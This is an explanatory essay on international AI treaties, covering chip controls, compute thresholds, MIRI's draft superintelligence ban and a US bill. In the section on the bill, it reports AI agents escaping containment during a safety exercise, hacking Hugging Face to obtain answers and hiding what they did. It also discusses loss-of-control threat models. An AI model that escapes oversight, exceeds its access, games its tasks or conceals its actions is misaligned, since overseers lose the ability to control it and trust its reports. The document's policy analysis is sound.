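# International AI agreements: whom they bind and what they forbid

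## The two choices in any agreement: who is restricted and what is forbidden

An international agreement on dangerous AI is a promise among states to limit how they, and the companies they govern, build, trade or use the most capable AI systems. Proposals for such agreements have multiplied since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Some would halt the most advanced development everywhere. Some would let a group of friendly states continue it while keeping the technology from their rivals. Others would only prevent a few countries from acquiring one dangerous capability.

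International AI agreements differ mainly in scope and severity. The scope of an agreement is the set of states and developers it restricts, whether or not they have signed it. Its severity is how much it forbids, from a single use or capability to all further development at the frontier. Drafters can set the two separately. For example, a very strict rule can apply to only a handful of states.

Three designs show how widely agreements can differ in whom they restrict and what they forbid. One bans superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, for every state. In another, a coalition of democracies shares AI chips and technology among its members and denies them to non-democratic states. The narrowest bars a short list of high-risk states from getting models that can help make bioweapons. High-risk states are those that others think likely to make,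 use or pass on weapons of mass destruction.

### Models, weights and chips

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The finished product is the set of weights, which is ordinary data. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category when a better one appears.

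A developer can keep a model's weights on its own machines and let customers send requests over the internet. It can then refuse a customer, watch for misuse and switch the service off. Or it can publish an open-weight model, which anyone may download. Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible and warn that users can remove the safety protections with further training. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the British government's AI testing institute found the most capable open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The finding doesn't establish a similar lag for other skills, but if there is one, a rule denying somebody a closed model delays them by only a matter of months unless it also covers publication.

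Capabilities also spread through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced a highly capable model using as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. The method works even when the stronger model's weights are secret. Because it requires an existing stronger model, distillation helps followers catch up but cannot by itself surpass the best model.

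Making a frontier model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For example, 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies.

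An agreement needs something that inspectors and customs officers can find, which is why so many proposals turn on AI chips, the data-centre processors that carry out these operations in bulk. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models:

- Large clusters are detectable. By their figures, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before anyone adds networking or cooling.
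- Chips are excludable. Whoever has the chip can cut other people off from it, and two users cannot use the same computing time.
- Chips are quantifiable. One can count them and measure their speed.
- The supply chain is concentrated. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only one company, ASML, builds.

Ideas are harder to restrict than compute. Once somebody publishes an algorithm, copying it costs almost nothing. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate trained models "high" only for concentration of supply, "medium" for excludability and "low" for the other two. Few organisations can make a frontier model, but an existing one is hard to detect and easy to move.

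Controls on AI chips have gaps. *Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated data collection from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. These figures exclude the computing power that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which Epoch AI notes is generally legal under US export rules. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, each year's sales exceed all previous sales combined, so a chip register that started a year late would initially be missing most of the world's AI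 computing power.

Training a model also takes far more chips than running one. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips to run. Control over large clusters therefore restricts developers much more than it restricts a government or group that has obtained someone else's weights. Sastry and colleagues add that small, specialised models with dangerous abilities may need little compute even to train.

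### Whom an agreement can restrict

An agreement with the widest scope binds every state, including the states that draft it and their allies. It also binds countries with little or no AI industry, because a developer could move there.

A narrower scope divides the world into a bloc and its outsiders. The members may have rules for themselves, but the main restriction falls on everyone else. A named list is narrower still and restricts only a few states. A bloc and a list can restrict the same states when the agreement is signed, but their defaults differ. A middle-income country with no frontier developer and no alliance with either side cannot buy under a bloc until the members admit it, whereas under a list it can buy until somebody adds its name. There are many such countries, so the default may decide more cases than the names that negotiators argue about.

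Whom an agreement restricts is separate from how many governments sign it. Even a single government can restrict foreign states. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, treats this as a distinct approach, in which a country regulates at home and relies on effects abroad, for example through export controls on the chip supply chain. A bloc has similar leverage over outsiders as long as it controls the supply chain, which is currently, according to an article in the magazine Persuasion, "unusually narrow and controlled by Western countries and like-minded democracies."

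An agreement also has to account for companies, because they build nearly all of the leading models. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, explains that a treaty can oblige governments to pass domestic laws binding their companies, or can place duties on the companies directly, which is rarer in international law. Either way, governments would probably have to enforce the rules. A state that signs but cannot control its own laboratories is covered formally but not in practice.

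### What an agreement can forbid

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts arms control agreements by the stage at which they intervene. Nonproliferation regimes keep states from getting the technology behind a weapon. Bans leave the technology available but prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling the weapon. Arms-limitation treaties permit production but cap the quantity. Rules on use let states keep the weapon but restrict what armies do with it in war.

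AI proposals include close equivalents of all of these, plus one borrowed from domestic regulation. A ban on development forbids everyone in scope from building the system. A ceiling lets them build up to a limit, usually an amount of training compute. A licence lets them exceed the limit once an authority has approved the project. Denial of access lets the holders keep building but forbids them from passing the resulting system, or the chips needed to make it, to certain others. A rule on use lets anyone have the system but prohibits particular applications, such as social scoring under the European Union's AI Act.

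These restrictions cannot all be ranked from harsh to mild, because denial of access affects parties differently. It barely restricts a coalition member, which loses only some exports, but it may be nearly as severe as a ban for an outsider that cannot make its own chips. Any claim about an agreement's severity therefore has to specify the party.

What an agreement forbids also depends on where it sets its compute thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found a ten-thousandfold range in published proposals, from 10^21 FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10^25 FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). Some drafts combine several rules. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would bar everyone from developing models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Domestic laws generally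 set higher thresholds and demand less. The AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order under President Biden required reports above 10^26 FLOP.

A fixed compute ceiling becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. Miotti and Wasil propose that states meet at least once a year to review the figure, and other researchers want it revised every couple of months. A ceiling that counts only the initial training run also misses later refinements and extra computation used while the model is answering, which Bengio and colleagues find are increasingly the source of recent gains.

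The alternative is to base the rule on what a model can do. Scholefield and colleagues are cautious about this because tests of AI capabilities are still immature. A model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. Drafters therefore have to decide who carries the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show a model is dangerous before they can stop it, so he wants tests convincing enough to do that. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers produce evidence of safety first, which would forbid far more even with the same tests and thresholds.

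CNAS finds that, historically, a weapon's military value has mattered most in whether states want to control it, and that control is more feasible when the line is clear and few states need to agree. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held so far because it is narrow and armies give up little, since they may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. Limits on submarine warfare collapsed once navies found them impractical to obey. A ban on superintelligence is at a disadvantage on these criteria, because states expect enormous value from advanced AI and there is no clear line where superintelligence begins. Drafters address the unclear line by banning something measurable that comes earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley,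 would have the United States and China lead an agreement that limits the scale of training and restricts dangerous research.

| Design | Who has to agree | Whom it restricts | What it forbids | Nearest type of arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | The US and China first, eventually every state | Every state and developer, signatories included | Training above a ceiling, and research that leads past it | Ban, carried out through limits |
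| Coalition of democracies | The members, above all those in the chip supply chain | Non-democratic states outside the coalition | Access to advanced chips and the means of making them | Nonproliferation, broad |
| Bioweapons rule | States whose developers have such models | A short list of high-risk states | Access to models with one capability | Nonproliferation, narrow |

### Restricting states that have not agreed

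The ban on superintelligence binds the same states that agree to it. The coalition and the bioweapons rule are instead agreements among some states to restrict others, who have no say.

Nonproliferation can also restrict states that have agreed to it, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with the signatories that gave up the bomb. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the treaty as a bargain in which most of the world goes without nuclear weapons and gets access to nuclear power as compensation. COCOM is a closer precedent for the coalition. Western governments used this Cold War committee to coordinate an embargo on the Eastern Bloc, which was never a party to it.

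A treaty creates no duties for a state that stays out of it, so an outsider that builds its own chips or trains its own models does not violate it. The members can police only themselves, their companies and their borders. The outsider also has no reason to admit inspectors unless it gets something in return.

Baker also sees a problem of legitimacy. A small group of states can reach agreement faster, which matters because AI is advancing quickly, but the harms from AI will cross the group's borders. States with no voice in the rules may refuse to join later. He suggests that a small agreement should commit to becoming global and stay open to any state that accepts its terms. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar commitment in their 1990 chemical weapons accord, which pledged them to work towards a worldwide prohibition. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime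 Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) allows more room for mixed membership. It predicts several overlapping institutions, some universal and others limited to countries that share values or have the relevant capabilities.

### Naming the danger first

Much of the disagreement over scope comes from disagreement about what could go wrong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four catastrophes: loss of control over AI systems, misuse, war between great powers, and the lock-in of bad conditions such as a stable global dictatorship. War depends partly on how states respond to the other three, and an agreement that excludes a great power can make it more likely. Loss of control, misuse, and lock-in call for agreements of different scope.

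Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims of its own and people can no longer stop it. Experts disagree about how likely this is. The danger comes from the system and the methods that produced it, so the developer's nationality and intentions offer little protection, even in a careful democracy. Baker points out that rules on use don't solve the problem, because a system can malfunction in a legal application. An agreement meant to prevent loss of control therefore has to cover every developer capable of building such a system, especially friendly ones, since they tend to be in the lead. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the resulting difficulty as a coordination problem in which nobody gains from a machine that goes rogue, but each state wants the benefits of AI and fears falling behind.

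The danger that a repressive state will gain lasting dominance depends on which country leads in AI and by how much. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay of June 2026 that AI is likely to become the dominant source of military and economic power, and that a country three years behind its rival could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen fighting Marines of the Second World War. On that view, a limit that holds everyone back equally is useful only if the rival complies, and a secret violation could be worse than no agreement. An agreement aimed at this danger would naturally restrict the states whose lead one fears. Amodei wants democracies to share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and admit other countries as they meet the coalition's standards. His argument assumes that the leading democracies will stay democratic once they have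 such power, so he asks members to adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression at home.

The risk of mass-casualty misuse depends on the least careful holder of a model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Good safeguards at ten companies do not make up for an eleventh company without them, because a person looking for help can go there. This supports an agreement that covers careless or hostile holders wherever they are. A list of high-risk states covers some of them but leaves out a company in a friendly state that publishes its model's weights, so a drafter worried about misuse has to ask whether states are the right thing to list.

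Barnett and Scher rate four strategies against their four dangers, and the ratings show that the choice of strategy depends heavily on which danger a drafter fears most. A US national project to build advanced AI first gets "low" for misuse, because a single guarded project limits how far the technology spreads, and "high" for loss of control, war and lock-in. Leaving development to lightly regulated companies gets "high" for both misuse and loss of control. A coordinated global halt gets "low" for everything except lock-in, where it gets "medium". These are the judgements of two researchers at MIRI, which favours a halt, and someone who thinks loss of control unlikely would rank the strategies quite differently.

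### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that n holders have a dangerous model, and that each causes a disaster in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them avoid disaster that year is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1%, the annual risk is 1% with one holder, 4.9% with five and 39.5% with fifty. Adding years raises the total risk in the same way as adding holders, so five holders over ten years also give a risk of 39.5%.

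If five developers each carry a 1% yearly risk of losing control of their AI, and a coalition shuts out two of them, the combined yearly risk falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. That reduction is worthwhile, but the remaining risk comes from the coalition's own members, and only rules that restrict them can lower it.

For misuse, the holders are unlikely to be equally careful. Suppose nine holders each pose a 0.1% risk and a tenth poses a 5% risk, for a combined risk of 5.9%. Halving the risk from all nine careful holders lowers the total only to 5.4%, while removing the careless one lowers it to 0.9%. A short list works very well in this case if the drafter knows which holder belongs on it. The formula is not useful for assessing dominance, where a second holder may even reduce the danger by denying the first a monopoly.

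Independence is a strong assumption. Developers copy one another's methods, distil one another's models and sometimes run the same weights, so a flaw in one system may be present in all of them. If fifty holders always failed together, the yearly risk would be 1%, the same as for a single holder. If no two ever failed in the same year, it would be 50%. The formula's 39.5% is between these limits, and nobody has the data to say where in that range the true risk lies.

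The calculation also treats p as fixed when n changes. Rivals in a race may skip precautions, and if competition doubled each of five developers' risk to 2%, the total would be 9.6%. An accident that everybody survived might instead make the remaining holders more careful. Drafters also have little control over n. Theft or distillation can add a holder without anyone noticing, and the open release of a dangerous model permanently adds everyone who has the few dozen chips needed to run it.

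## Designing a ban on superintelligence that covers every state

A ban on superintelligence aims to ensure that no one has it. The most detailed draft of such a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with notes that explain the choices and cite older treaties with similar terms. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and leave many details to negotiators, but the draft is specific enough to show what a ban would require of a government, a company or a university.

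### What the MIRI draft forbids

Under Article I of the MIRI draft, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, so the parties also promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward" it. The model for this article is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges nuclear powers not to help others get the bomb. The MIRI draft goes further by also requiring parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence in countries outside the agreement.

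A general promise not to build superintelligence is hard to enforce, so Scher and colleagues tie it to limits on training compute. Any unauthorised training above those limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

| Training compute | What changes above this amount | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | A run needs advance approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
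| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of a model that already exists | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | 2 years |

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first report it and give the agreement's technical body supervised access to the code and data. The run may use only techniques from an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities during the run, the technical body can order a pause. It can also authorise exceptions, even above the ceiling, for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

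The ceiling is low by current standards. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by the middle of 2025. According to MIRI's own summary of the draft, about 30 had passed 10^25. The first of these was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and the ceiling would limit new models to less than a tenth of its training compute.

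Companies could still sell access to existing models, and people who had downloaded open weights could still run them, since nobody can recall those weights. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to these models. The draft would therefore roughly freeze general-purpose AI at its level when the agreement took effect, which would be much higher in 2027 than in 2025.

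### How the thresholds fit together

The draft also limits the hardware that anyone may operate unmonitored, because a limit on training compute would mean little if people could train models out of inspectors' sight. A group of linked chips with more capacity than 16 H100s may run only in a declared facility, where inspectors monitor what the chips are doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Few hobbyists would come near the limit, but one rack-sized Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server exceeds it. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned, while some owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

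The hardware limit and the compute limits are connected by a simple formula. If a training run needs C operations, and the developer has n chips that each perform at most s operations per second and spend a fraction u of that capacity on useful work, the run takes

t = C / (n × s × u).

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers (FP8). At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FP8 operations per second (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5). At that rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic", so most real clusters would be slower.

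The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could thus secretly pass the reporting threshold in a week, but would need to run the machines for two years to pass the ceiling. Scher and colleagues accept that someone could secretly pass the threshold, because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. For the ceiling, they rely on how long it would take to pass, during which time one of the owner's colleagues might also report the project.

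The limit on further training fits the hardware rule less well. The same 16 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so somebody could give a powerful open-weight model a forbidden amount of extra training without owning any chips that the agreement monitors. This may be the weakest point in the arithmetic, since Bengio and colleagues found that gains increasingly come from refinement after the initial training run.

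Cheating is even easier for someone who can combine clusters. Ten groups of 16 chips, costing about $5 million in all, would reach the 10^24 ceiling in 73 days if they could work together efficiently. The draft counts chips as one cluster whenever their owner networks them for a shared workload, and restricts research into training across scattered hardware. It also requires developers to count the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't halve the total.

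The thresholds also have to change together. If the technical body lowered the ceiling tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP, it would have to cut the hardware limit from 16 chips to fewer than two to preserve the two-year delay. That limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100, so even the limit of 16 is ambitious.

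### Why the draft restricts research

Better algorithms would force the compute ceiling down. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and governments would have to choose between monitoring people's homes and giving up on the ceiling. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A method outside deep learning might need so little compute that it would fall below the thresholds.

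Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research into more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them, as well as work that would undermine verification. Some of this research could continue under review. States would have to prohibit the rest within their borders and could not share it with others. The draft explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

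The boundary will be hard to draw. A technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one, and a more efficient chip also runs permitted software more cheaply. Scher and colleagues hope the restriction will do little harm outside AI but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". It is probably the term in the draft that goes furthest beyond what states have accepted for a civilian technology.

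### Who decides, and for how long

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others later. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body, which would do the daily work under a Director-General. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change a compute threshold, the hardware limit or the boundary of restricted research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

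This arrangement has a very wide scope, but the United States and China control it. Every training run in the monitored band needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, so a university in São Paulo that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need the consent of two foreign governments. Transfers of chipmaking equipment require consensus in the council even when both buyer and seller belong to the agreement, so China could block the delivery of a Dutch lithography machine to a factory in Arizona, and the United States could block one to Shanghai. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly and reflects where the power lies. But the consensus rule can slow it down, because either member can refuse to lower a training ceiling that better algorithms have made too high.

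The draft has no end date. The halt is expected to last as long as it takes to make advanced AI safe, possibly decades, and the draft suggests several conditions for the parties to meet before the limits are loosened. One is that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record over many years of solving its problems. Others are agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

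These conditions include no test for whether the world has met them, so somebody would have to decide. Fundamental amendments also need consensus in the council, so a single member could keep the ban in place after everybody else had concluded it was safe to proceed. A government that expected to lose the race after the ban ended would have a reason to block the change.

### Why it covers every state, and what that costs

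Scher and colleagues argue that a halt should cover every state because developers outside a narrower one would soon catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Six months is an estimate of how long the American lead would last, and superintelligence would not necessarily arrive at the end of it. A Chinese company that caught up would have no stronger American model to imitate, and might then advance more slowly than it did while catching up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far superintelligence is from today's models. But the argument for universality doesn't depend on the exact figure, because as long as somebody else is still advancing, a partial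 halt mostly changes who builds superintelligence first.

The draft gives countries outside the agreement several reasons to join. Requests to buy AI chips would by default be approved for members and denied for outsiders, who could only rent computing power in monitored facilities. Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China would not accept it as a state party. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement for chips similar to the one Taiwan already has with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets nuclear inspectors in even though Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

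The paper acknowledges that its proposed agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. Verification could leak sensitive information, and an authoritarian government could use some of the agreement's mechanisms for its own ends. The paper argues that these drawbacks are acceptable because many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, far above the risk regulators tolerate in the nuclear industry. The evidence for that figure is mixed. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything, which suggests that most put it lower.

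### Deciding what counts as superintelligence

In Article II, Scher and colleagues operationally define superintelligence as any AI whose superhuman cognitive performance would let it plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, rather than using the usual definition. No model as of late 2026 is known to meet this definition, and only a catastrophe could conclusively show that one did. This weakens the draft less than one might expect, because states violate it by exceeding the compute limits, so no tribunal has to decide whether a system was superintelligent.

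The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, relies much more heavily on its definitions. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, after which companies would need a charter (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. As domestic law, the bill has a much narrower scope than the MIRI draft, but it would require the new department to pursue international agreements with the same aim (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

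The definition changed before the bill reached Congress. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to that level. The leading models of late 2026 very probably meet this definition, because a system need only match people, and only in a broad range of tasks. The summary also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or a specialist.

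Under the bill as introduced, a system that only matches human ability no longer qualifies. Stan describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reports that the system must exceed human ability. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could reasonably disagree about whether current models qualify, because the answer depends on how one counts domains and which humans one chooses for comparison. Current models beat most people at most written tasks that take a few hours, but the answer is less clear for work that takes months, and a comparison with the best specialist in each field would probably exclude them.

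Both versions have a second test, which closely resembles the MIRI definition and covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The September summary gives undermining the US government as an example of this, so its test could cover a system that is far from able to threaten humanity as a whole.

Current models are more likely to fall under another part of the bill. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, highlights the bill's list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first characteristic is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call, include helping to design weapons of mass destruction,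 deceiving people and modifying the system's own functions.

By the sponsors' own account, some models have already crossed this line. In a press release quoted by Reason, they warned that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions, another listed trait, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". There is evidence for both claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. This behaviour seems to show two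 of the listed traits.

Reason treats this breadth as a defect, and it is a serious one in a law that carries prison sentences. A developer can't know for certain before training which traits a model will have, yet the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The bill also covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which makes the boundary even vaguer. However, someone who wants to stop AI development before superintelligence might see the breadth as the purpose. Scher and colleagues also want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research.

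The MIRI draft forbids new training above 10^24 FLOP but lets people keep using existing models. The bill's general pause starts at 10^25 FLOP, but its list of traits could make it illegal to possess a model that millions of people already use. A negotiator who used the bill's language in a treaty would be asking other governments to switch off working systems, which is a much larger demand than not building new ones.

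Other lawmakers have proposed different definitions. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 defines an advanced system by a threshold of 10^26 operations and includes long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence. Sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Casar has suggested a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, but as Reason points out, the current bill uses that term once and never defines it.

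Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, and chose to limit compute only because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A compute ceiling lets a developer, an inspector and a foreign government all work out beforehand whether a planned training run is legal.

### Two milder treaties

Some people who share the sponsors' fears want a less severe rule. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Two earlier treaty proposals were also global in scope but had less institutional machinery or a weaker prohibition.

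Miotti and Wasil published a proposal in 2023 whose main provision was a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. It also included emergency response plans, channels of communication between governments, protection for whistleblowers and a promise to avoid an arms race. Miotti and Wasil left the means of enforcement to later negotiation. The proposal was simpler than the MIRI draft, which has councils, chip registers and research controls.

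It was milder only in this sense, because its suggested figure of 10^21 FLOP was a thousand times lower than MIRI's ceiling. On the same assumptions as before, a single H100 would reach 10^21 FLOP in about twelve days. To enforce such a cap, a state would have to track individual chips, whereas small clusters can go unmonitored under MIRI's ceiling. The cap offers a wide margin of safety on paper but would be almost impossible to police. Miotti has not softened since. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a prohibition now instead of after "another warning shot".

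After reviewing such proposals, Scholefield and colleagues suggested a conditional AI safety treaty. Like MIRI's proposal, it sets a compute threshold, but crossing it would trigger oversight rather than a ban. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

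The condition makes this treaty much easier to accept for a government that doubts the danger. Such a government gives up nothing at the start, and if it is right, the pause never comes. A government that fears superintelligence gets less protection, because the pause depends on auditors recognising the danger in time with tests that are still immature. The institutes would also have to stop a project after its owner had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, perhaps against the wishes of the government that funds the institutes.

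The choice between the two approaches depends on which mistake a drafter would rather risk. A ban can hold back safe systems, possibly for decades, while a conditional treaty can let through a dangerous system that passed its audit. The conditional treaty would be the better choice if people could recover from the second mistake, as they do from most industrial accidents, but Scher and colleagues believe they could not.

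### Objections to a ban

Many AI researchers have regarded a ban as premature. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024. He compared calls to urgently work out how to control superhuman AI to a demand in 1925 to work out how to control airliners that would carry hundreds of people across the oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers could not have made such aircraft safe before anyone had invented the turbojet, and they learned to do so afterwards by building and refining them.

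LeCun's comparison rests partly on superintelligence being a long way off. That has become much harder to maintain now that AI is speeding up AI research, although METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and does not measure how near superintelligence is. The comparison also assumes that engineers can learn from failures, as they do after an air crash, which kills the people on board but leaves investigators to improve the next aircraft. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems of control to appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a failure. They also argue that waiting makes a ban harder to enforce, because chips spread and governments may build secret facilities.

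By late 2026 there is more reason to worry that the draft comes too late. It controls training, on the assumption that no existing model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained an AI that can do a large part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would take more invasive measures. METR's findings suggest that at least one company is approaching that point. A negotiator using the 2025 text today should therefore ask whether it is still safe to let everyone keep their current models.

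A ban would also forgo benefits, as the proposal acknowledges. It would let people keep today's models and build new ones for particular purposes, such as medicine. These exceptions would preserve some benefits, but only a small part of the largest gains if those would come from general-purpose systems that can do research in every field, as many developers expect. Some people would die because treatments arrived later. How much weight this deserves depends mainly on the probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts it at 10% will accept a long delay, while someone who puts it at one in ten thousand will think the ban gives up decades of medical progress and economic growth for very little.

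Some who accept the need for a halt would prefer a short one, during which AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because an early system may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and one capable enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. A negotiator could base a compromise on that, with a fixed review date, though the draft doesn't include one.

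MIRI concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defends its proposed limits as a technical necessity, since a limit on compute alone would leave progress through better algorithms untouched. It also expects the restrictions to affect few people, because only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute. As a precedent, MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear knowledge secret from the moment of its discovery. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons research needed rare materials and mostly took place in government laboratories, while AI research takes place largely in companies and universities, in many countries, and a good idea can fit into a few pages of text. The failed attempt to restrict RSA encryption in the 1970s may be a better guide to how such a rule would fare.

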